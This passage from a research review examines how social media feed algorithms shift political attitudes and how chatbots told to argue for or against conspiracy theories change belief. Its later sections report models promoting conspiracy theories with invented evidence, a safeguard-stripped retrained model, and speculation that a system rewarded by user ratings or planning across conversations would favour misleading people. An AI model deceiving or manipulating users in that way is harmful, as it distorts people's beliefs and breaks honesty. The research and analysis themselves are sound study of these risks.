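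One part of the formula, "Downstream MSI", did account for reactions several steps ahead. It raised a post's position if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. It counted other people's predicted reactions to the same post, not the same person's future opinions. This kind of ranking favours posts that provoke one person after another, but it does not reward changing a user so that they react more next month.

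Political parties noticed the new incentives. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that, during the same research trip, Polish parties described a "social civil war" online.

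These accounts are direct evidence of how some parties understood the ranking, but weaker evidence of its effects. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its attacks. There was also no comparison group of parties whose posts were still ranked the old way. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed. That is true, but it does not address whether the ranking change made parties' posts angrier.

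Facebook's later decisions are more informative because the company had data that outsiders lacked. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes from 2017. By 2019, company data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that Facebook eventually cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero while still giving extra weight to "love" and "sad".

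In spring 2020, Facebook reduced downstream MSI for posts about health and civic matters, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. When the team proposed extending the change to other subjects, Mark Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an internal memo, not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote an employee who wrote that usage and engagement dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off altogether.

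### Moving hostile posts up and down

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram cast doubt on whether any of this changes political attitudes. Researchers working with Meta gave people chronological feeds, removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. But each of these changes affects hostile posts only indirectly. A chronological feed, for example, removes the algorithm's selection of all posts, not just hostile ones.

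*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that targeted hostile political posts. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X and rearranged their feeds with a browser extension, without the company's help. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party, and a post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

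Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of some participants. For others, it added more hostile posts that agreed with their own politics. Each group had its own control group. Before and after, everybody rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Change to the feed | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | 95% confidence interval |
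|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Reducing and increasing exposure to hostile posts changed people's feelings by nearly equal amounts, and Piccardi and colleagues call the effects symmetric. But the reduction involved many more posts. Before the changes, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what people saw, or roughly 17 posts a day for someone who viewed the average number of posts. Reducing exposure removed about 15 of them, and increasing it added about four. Per post, the added ones changed feelings more than four times as much as the removed ones.

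That would be a large response asymmetry, with hostility much easier to produce than warmth, but the data can't establish it. At the weak end of its confidence interval, the effect of adding posts is only 0.17 degrees, which is less per post than the central estimate for removing them. The inserted posts also differed from the removed ones, because the extension inserted only posts that matched the reader's politics. The first few hostile posts of the day may also have more effect than the fifteenth. A fair test would add and remove the same number of similar posts, with many more participants.

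The emotional effects were short-lived. When asked in the middle of their feeds, people shown fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry than their controls on a 100-point scale, and people shown more were about 5 points angrier. In the survey after the experiment, neither group differed reliably from its controls. The change in feelings towards the other party was still present in that survey, but the researchers did not follow people long enough to see whether the change in one direction lasted longer than the change in the other.

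Neither change had a detectable effect on time spent, likes or reposts. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This complicates the Upworthy result. If the pattern holds generally, a ranker may amplify hostility mainly because it amplifies politics, and a third of the political posts these people saw were hostile. A feed could then replace hostile political posts with moderate ones without losing much engagement.

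### Ranking by what people say they want

One alternative is to rank posts by whether people say they want to see them. Milli and colleagues simulated this with tweets they had already collected, picking the ten that each person rated highest out of about 20. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and animosity than Twitter's.

Most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by political opponents. The new feed also had less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards opponents as before. Readers' feelings about the two groups did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. People disliked seeing their own group insulted more than seeing their opponents insulted, and a feed built on their answers reproduced that preference.

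Milli and colleagues avoided much of the problem with a small change, breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without animosity towards opponents. Ties were common because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". With this change, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. But the ranking no longer depends on users' wishes alone, because someone has to decide that animosity is undesirable. The test also had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates could perhaps find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome, but it would need many more answers than users normally give, since most people rarely fill in surveys or press a button to reject a post.

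### Ranking by what both sides might approve of

Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. The largest test of it so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which altered desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the American presidential election. It assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which had won a competition between research teams.

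| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation | Estimated time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | Not significant | Up |
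| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant | Down |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 standard deviations | Up |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. If scores followed a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile. The gap in warmth between the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own side. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change undid about two and a half years of growth. Empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change detectably.

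The result is barely significant at the 5% level, and polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had preregistered. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be 40%. But chance is a less likely explanation here because all five estimates for polarisation were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a shift of similar size with a different method.

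Diverse Approval, the purest version of bridging, used predicted approval from both sides. It had no significant effect on polarisation and significantly reduced time on X. Moving constructive posts up was not clearly effective by itself either, although the difference between it and the version that also moved toxic posts down was not statistically clear. Add News worked about as well as that combined version without moving anything down, so the results do not show that any one component is necessary.

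People's experience of the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed, and some of the news was probably unpleasant. The ranker that moved toxic posts down caused no significant decline, so it offered the best combination of results. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, describes an experiment in which a different algorithm, which held back extreme users, reduced divisive content and even increased enjoyment.

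On average, the five rankers changed the time people spent on each platform only slightly. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A ranking algorithm that was good at maximising time on X would already have made the changes that raised it, so X's algorithm was probably not doing that. It may have been optimising for other kinds of engagement, or for the user's next reaction rather than the length of the whole visit. A feed can therefore show many hostile posts even when showing fewer would keep people there longer.

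Altering feeds for six months did not change these attitudes more than Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment did. The comparison is rough because the treatments and measures differed, but it suggests that a feed's effect levels off quickly. If so, a system that planned months ahead would gain little from a long campaign to make people hostile, and a ranker that optimizes only for the current day could already achieve most of the same effect.

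A large limitation of browser extensions is that they change what a person reads but not what everyone else writes. Polish politicians said they attacked their opponents more because Facebook's ranking rewarded it, and the users Brady and colleagues studied expressed more outrage when it earned them likes. Stray and colleagues expect changing a whole platform to reduce polarisation more than an extension does, because people who post would adapt to the new incentives and less polarised readers would share fewer polarising posts. Their experiment could not measure either effect, and people who have built an audience by posting outrage might be slow to stop.

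## The X feed experiment, in which switching off did not undo the effect

The browser-extension experiments tested feed changes designed by researchers, whereas Gauthier and colleagues studied the algorithm that X itself was running in the summer of 2023. They tested both switching it on and switching it off. X offered two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you", the default, added posts from other accounts and let the algorithm choose the order.

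The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them again. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

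The study contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed measures the effect of turning the algorithm on. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, the same comparison measures the effect of turning it off.

| Attitude after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
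|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching on the algorithmic feed increased the weight people gave to Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It made people 5.5 points more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 7.4 points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, people moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If scores followed a bell curve, this shift would move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

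Switching off changed none of the three attitudes by more than about one point. The combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. On a combined measure of the two, both estimates were within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one of the researchers' own institutions, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities. However, Piccardi and colleagues did shift affective polarisation within a week by moving only hostile posts.

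### Whether the two effects really differ

A significant result in one group and a null result in another do not show that the effects differ. The estimate from the smaller group might be too large by chance, and a modest reversal in the larger group might have gone undetected. Gauthier and colleagues put a direct test of symmetry in their supplement, but the article does not give the result.

The published estimates allow a rough version of the test. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the two effects would be equal and opposite, so they would add up to zero. On the combined index they are +0.124 and +0.017, which add up to 0.141. Their P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, so the standard error of the sum is

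√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049.

The sum is therefore 2.9 standard errors from zero, and a result at least that far from zero would happen by chance about four times in a thousand. The asymmetry is less certain for individual questions, where the same calculation gives P values of about 0.02 for policy priorities, 0.04 for Zelensky and 0.10 for the Trump investigations.

Because of the group sizes, the null result for switching off is much more precise than the estimated effect of switching on. The 95% confidence interval for switching off runs from about −0.03 to +0.06 on the index, so any reversal was probably less than a quarter of the estimated shift from switching on. The interval for switching on extends down to 0.04.

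Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and fell by 0.06 when they switched it off. By the rough test, the sizes of these two changes are not clearly different (P is about 0.19). People's activity may therefore have responded to the current feed in both directions, while their opinions moved only when they switched the algorithm on.

### Different people or different histories

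The experiment randomized who switched feeds, but not which feed each user started on. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than those who started on the algorithmic feed, and more likely to be white, to have a degree and to use X for hard news.

A remaining explanation, which involves no lasting effect, is that people who stay on the default feed may be less sensitive to what a feed shows them. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off would then affect them. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by reweighting each group to resemble the other socially and demographically, and the results held. They also predicted from people's characteristics who would have been on the chronological feed, but this prediction did not explain who responded. They concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire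 for control, could still influence both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

The levels in the table offer some support for persistence. After seven weeks on the algorithm, former chronological users had views close to those of people who had been on it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm had already shifted the long-term users' views before the experiment began. That would also suggest that the effect levels off. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. If the effect does level off, they may not shift much further. But the two groups were never random samples of the same population, so the match could be a coincidence.

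No group in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed and back. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless describes the effects as "shown to persist" after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment supports that claim only indirectly, because it did not control users' earlier exposure to the algorithm. A direct test would move chronological users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then return a random half of them to the chronological feed. If that half kept their new opinions, differences between people who choose different feeds could not explain the persistence.

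### A change stored in the list of followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues start their explanation of the asymmetry with what the algorithm showed people. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of a volunteer's two feeds, whichever one the volunteer was using. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0% respectively. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of it, compared with 26.7% of the chronological feed.

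Among participants who shared their account names, those who switched the algorithm on went on to follow more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). They did not follow more liberal accounts. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

Accounts that people follow keep appearing in the chronological feed, so this change lasts after the algorithm is switched off. To measure it, Gauthier and colleagues looked at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, which show what they would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. They describe this as a 60% increase, which implies a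 rise from about 15% to 24%. The algorithm's choice of posts raised the conservative share by only 2.9 points for a given user, so the accounts people started following may have mattered more than the ranking that led people to them. However, the 9-point estimate is imprecise and could be as low as 2.6.

This is a persistence asymmetry, but it may come from the list of accounts a user follows rather than from how the user's beliefs change. Suppose a user's opinions simply follow the mix of posts they see, with no stubbornness and no bias towards either side. The algorithm introduces this user to several conservative activists, the user follows them, and the user's opinions shift. After turning the algorithm off, the user still follows the activists and sees their posts, so the new opinions remain. Restoring the old list of accounts would restore the old opinions.

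The experiment also does not show a response asymmetry, because the two pushes were unequal. Among the 599 people whose feeds the extension recorded at the end, switching on raised the share of conservative posts by 0.35 standard deviations, while switching off did not significantly change it. The people who switched off never received an equally large push in the liberal direction, so nobody knows whether they would have resisted one. The easy direction here may come from how people use the site. They follow an account when they see an interesting post, but need a separate reason to go back and unfollow it.

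The explanation predicts that attitudes should change when people lose contact with the accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments that paid people to take such a break. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. Before the 2020 election, deactivation reduced people's reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the later experiment lasted six weeks and included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that losing contact with the accounts caused the changes, because deactivation also removes friends, advertisements and everything else on the site.

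Conservative posts rose more as a share of political posts for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). Yet the change in opinions seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues think these users were more willing to accept conservative messages, but warn that their sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. The loss of news coverage may also have contributed. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm silences traditional media and that more radical voices fill the gap.

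### The same switch on Facebook and Instagram

One of the Meta experiments that found no effect on polarisation had also turned feed algorithms off. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, a three-month study around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues also found no significant effect on political knowledge or other important attitudes.

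This experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, while the X experiment also tested switching it on. If Facebook's algorithm had already led people to the groups and pages they followed, a chronological feed would keep showing them posts from the same sources. The experiment could therefore have missed earlier political influence, though many people took it as evidence that feed algorithms have little. Belén Laspra, another of the researchers who spoke to Science Media Centre Spain, considers the hypothesis that an algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow to be the X study's most important contribution.

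However, persistence cannot explain all of the Facebook result. Affective polarisation was one of the main outcomes in that experiment, and on X it did not change even when people switched the algorithm on. The results of the two experiments are consistent for that outcome, so there is no lasting change to explain. The persistence hypothesis is more useful for opinions on policy and current events, where X's algorithm had an effect when people first switched it on.

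The Facebook comparison is also complicated because people who kept the algorithmic feed did not use Facebook's ordinary algorithm for the whole study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Participants on the chronological feed also still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared.

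Small effects could matter too. Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, calculates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that three of the 2020 experiments rule out effects on affective polarisation above about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year, so an experiment lasting a few weeks could miss an effect as large as a typical year's growth. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the growth, partly because the growth began 20 years before social media existed.

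Like the browser-extension experiments, these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals but not what everyone else posted. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate the effect of switching everyone at once, using a simulation fitted to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, when everyone had a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. Switching everyone could therefore change the structure of a debate even if switching scattered individuals has no detectable effect on them.

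In the simulation, users cannot retweet an account that they did not retweet in the previous month. This leaves out the step that Gauthier and colleagues consider decisive, in which an algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then keep following. The simulation also tracks retweets, not opinions, so it cannot show whether switching the algorithm off for everybody would reverse the political shift.

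### What the algorithm was optimising

The X experiment does not show that the algorithm planned the shift. Gauthier and colleagues observed which posts the algorithm showed, not the objective it was maximising. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which is what ranking by predicted engagement would produce. An algorithm that ranks this way could show an activist's post because the reader is likely to react to it that day. If the reader then follows the activist, the effect lasts, even though the software made no prediction about the reader's later politics.

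Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, regards the change in attitudes as a possible by-product of competition for attention. He thinks the same kind of ranking could favour other political views in other countries. Gauthier and colleagues say that a platform's effects can also depend on its owner's preferences. Elon Musk had bought the company months before the experiment, but they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content under previous owners.

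In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, the researchers built the feeds themselves, which avoids the question of the owner's politics. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes how they assigned 2,000 American partisans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that gave less weight to extreme users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed amplified contentious political posts over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Each person kept one assigned feed for the whole period, so the experiment did not replicate the X study and could not show whether the effects of an engagement-based feed continue after someone stops using it.

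A planner would benefit more from followed accounts than a myopic ranker does, because one well-placed post can lead to a follow that shapes the feed for months. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about permanent changes is similar in that a single push was enough. But the planner would seek such a lasting change only if users were worth more to it afterwards. The X experiment cannot show whether they were. Engagement rose when people switched the algorithm on, but livelier posts could account for the whole increase even if nobody's opinions changed.

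## Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Researchers can compare persuasion in opposite directions more evenly with chatbots than in the X experiment, because they can keep the same model and change only the side it argues for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

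Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with a chatbot and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, they also allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Average belief in the conspiracy theory under discussion started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. The gap of about 1.5 points could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1-point advantage for debunking to a 4-point advantage for promotion, so a large average difference is unlikely. In Study 2, 814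 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o, and belief rose by 11.9 points after promotion and fell by 12.9 after debunking. The ordinary safeguards rarely stopped the model, which still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so the debunking model was usually arguing for the truth, but this gave it no measurable advantage on average. The experiments show how people respond, not what an AI system would choose to do, because the researchers decided whether the models argued for or against a theory and the models received no reward for changing anyone's mind.

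### Why the participants had to be unsure

Someone who rates a theory at 95 out of 100 can move down by 95 points but up by only 5. Believers and sceptics also differ in personality and outlook. An experiment that debunked theories among believers and promoted them among sceptics therefore couldn't separate the effect of arguing for or against a theory from the effect of differences between the two groups.

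*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A chatbot raised support by 14.8 points on a 100-point scale among strong opponents, but lowered it by only 5.6 points among strong supporters. Support may be easier to raise than to lower, or the supporters may have held firmer views. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each group heard only one side.

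Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 and whose written reasons showed real doubt. They then randomly assigned these people to promotion or debunking, so the two groups were similar in both their initial beliefs and the kinds of people they included.

However, these results provide little evidence about people who have already made up their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory, with an average rating of about 81. Debunking lowered belief by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in the other, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject. Firm believers' ratings therefore fell about as much as those of unsure people. Neither paper includes a matching attempt to convince firm sceptics.

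### Large shifts, corrections and public posts

Debunking and promotion had similar average effects in Study 1, but debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion produced more small changes. Part of this difference probably comes from the scale, because the average person started at 55 and had more room to fall than to rise. The starting ratings had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If they followed a bell curve, about 91% of people had room to fall by 40 points, but only about 67% had room to rise by 40. Among people with enough room, the rates would be roughly 18% for debunking and 10% for promotion.

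Which direction is easier may therefore depend on how much belief change is required. A system rewarded equally for each point of belief change would get about as much reward from promoting conspiracy theories as from debunking them, but one rewarded only for completely changing someone's mind would get more from debunking.

For ethical reasons, everyone in the promotion group also had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. One participant in Study 2 rated their belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour at 49 before the promotion, 99 after it and 10 after the correction. On average, the correction in Study 1 lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. In Study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started. People had not become entrenched in their new beliefs,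 and there was no sign that the correction backfired on average.

But people who received the correction did not end as far below their starting belief as people who heard only the debunking. Debunking alone left people 12.1 points below their starting belief in Study 1 and 12.9 points below in Study 2. The promotion may have had a lasting effect, as misinformation often does even after it is retracted. The comparison is imperfect because the correction targeted the chatbot's false claims, while ordinary debunking targeted the whole theory.

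The conditions also favoured the correction, which came within minutes and after a warning that the AI may have given participants false information. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually get neither a quick correction nor a warning. In Study 4, people in the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking effect persisted. This does not show that debunking is harder to reverse, because the corrective conversation contained only rebuttals of false claims, not arguments for the theory.

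The asymmetry was clearest in what people would say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. Even with the two most effective models, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than nine points, and this increase was not quite statistically significant.

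Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that may be false, partly because doing so can damage their reputation. The difference remained among people whose belief had not moved towards the side the chatbot argued, so the chatbot's persuasiveness does not fully explain it. Using a chatbot to promote a theory would therefore be much less useful for getting people to spread it than for getting them to believe it.

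A platform that profited equally from every post would have little reason to favor either debunking or promotion. Debunking mostly replaced supporting posts with opposing ones, for a net drop in posts of about 2 percentage points. Promotion by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most effective models, increased supporting posts by 8.8 points and reduced opposing ones by 5.5, for a net gain of about 3.

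### Higher ratings for the model that misled people

Participants in Study 1 rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also said the promoting model gave them more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10) and was more collaborative, but they rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. Study 2 produced the same pattern, although the difference in trust was only marginally significant.

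In one sentence about the pooled results of the four studies, the paper instead reports higher ratings for the debunking model. This is probably an error, because it contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the separate results of Studies 1 and 2. The trust advantage it reports for the debunking model, 0.09 standard deviations, is also the same size as the promoting model's advantage in both of those studies.

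The two models changed beliefs by similar amounts, but a system rewarded by ratings would receive more reward for promoting conspiracy theories. A developer could select for this by accident. With the gap in argument strength from Study 1, about 150 conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect which one users preferred, and a developer who kept the higher-rated version would keep the one that promoted conspiracy theories. The system would not need to plan ahead, because the rating comes immediately after the conversation.

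However, the promoting model's advantage may come from agreeing with the user. Participants chose theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement while the promoting model could affirm it. If agreement explains the advantage, firm sceptics might rate the debunking model higher. Training chatbots on user ratings can be risky partly because it would then push each user further in the direction they already leaned.

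A pleasant chatbot is not necessarily more persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found sycophancy almost everywhere in spoken conversations, but the sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, not how much their opinions changed. Optimising for ratings could therefore make a chatbot more flattering without making it more persuasive.

Ratings also give little protection against false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

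The increase in trust might also help a system that plans over several conversations. Across the four conspiracy studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions. If trust caused this, the trust gained from one promoting conversation would add about 1.8 points to the gap between a person's belief after later promotion and after later debunking. That gap was about 26 points in Study 1, so the gain is small. A chatbot would therefore have little reason to spend a conversation on building trust, unlike the robot that cleared bottles before reaching for the wine glass.

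### An instruction to use only accurate claims

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues tested whether a simple instruction could make promotion harder. They told the ordinary GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Among 818 people, promotion raised belief by 4.6 points and debunking lowered it by 11.0. The instruction cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and did not clearly weaken debunking. Explicitly false claims fell from 22.8% of the promoting model's claims in Study 2 to 5.9%.

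The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the promotion conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it by presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model followed its instructions but was less persuasive. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. However, if those conversations lowered the average as much as reported, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest, and weaker persuasion would explain slightly more than half of the reduction from Study 2.

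Some promotion still worked because true statements can mislead. A chatbot can pick suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them together so that a false conclusion seems to follow. Checking each claim separately would not prevent this. In Study 3, belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of promotion conversations whose claims were most accurate.

Study 3 shows that a designer can make it harder for a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories than to debunk them, without changing the audience. Under the accuracy instruction, debunking moved belief about 2.4 times as far per conversation as promotion did. This is close to the two-to-one ratio on the ladder, so if the effects of repeated conversations add up, an accuracy rule might deter a system that gets one conversation but only delay one that can talk to the same person every day. Costello and colleagues tested a single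 conversation, so nobody knows whether the effects add up.

A stronger restriction can stop a model from promoting a conspiracy theory at all. In Study 4, researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Each model had its normal safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

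| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused in 15.6%. An operator who wanted to spread conspiracy theories would have achieved the opposite with this model and prompt. This is like blocking influence in one direction, whereas the accuracy instruction only made it harder. GPT-5.2 shows that a powerful model can have such a restriction, although the other three developers' models did not. An operator can still choose a different model, or retrain one as in Study 1.

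The easier direction varied among the three models that usually followed the instruction. When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. A rough test suggests that Claude was better at promotion (P is about 0.03) and Gemini at debunking (P is about 0.02), while the difference for Grok could be chance. The easier direction can therefore depend on the persuader as well as the person being persuaded. Claude also made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief the most, so making more false claims did not go with being more persuasive.

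### Evidence as the main ingredient

An accuracy rule can make chatbots less effective at promoting conspiracy theories because they persuade mainly by presenting what look like facts. In their first experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. They found no detectable difference when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, or told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and reduced belief by 3.8 points rather than 10.9.

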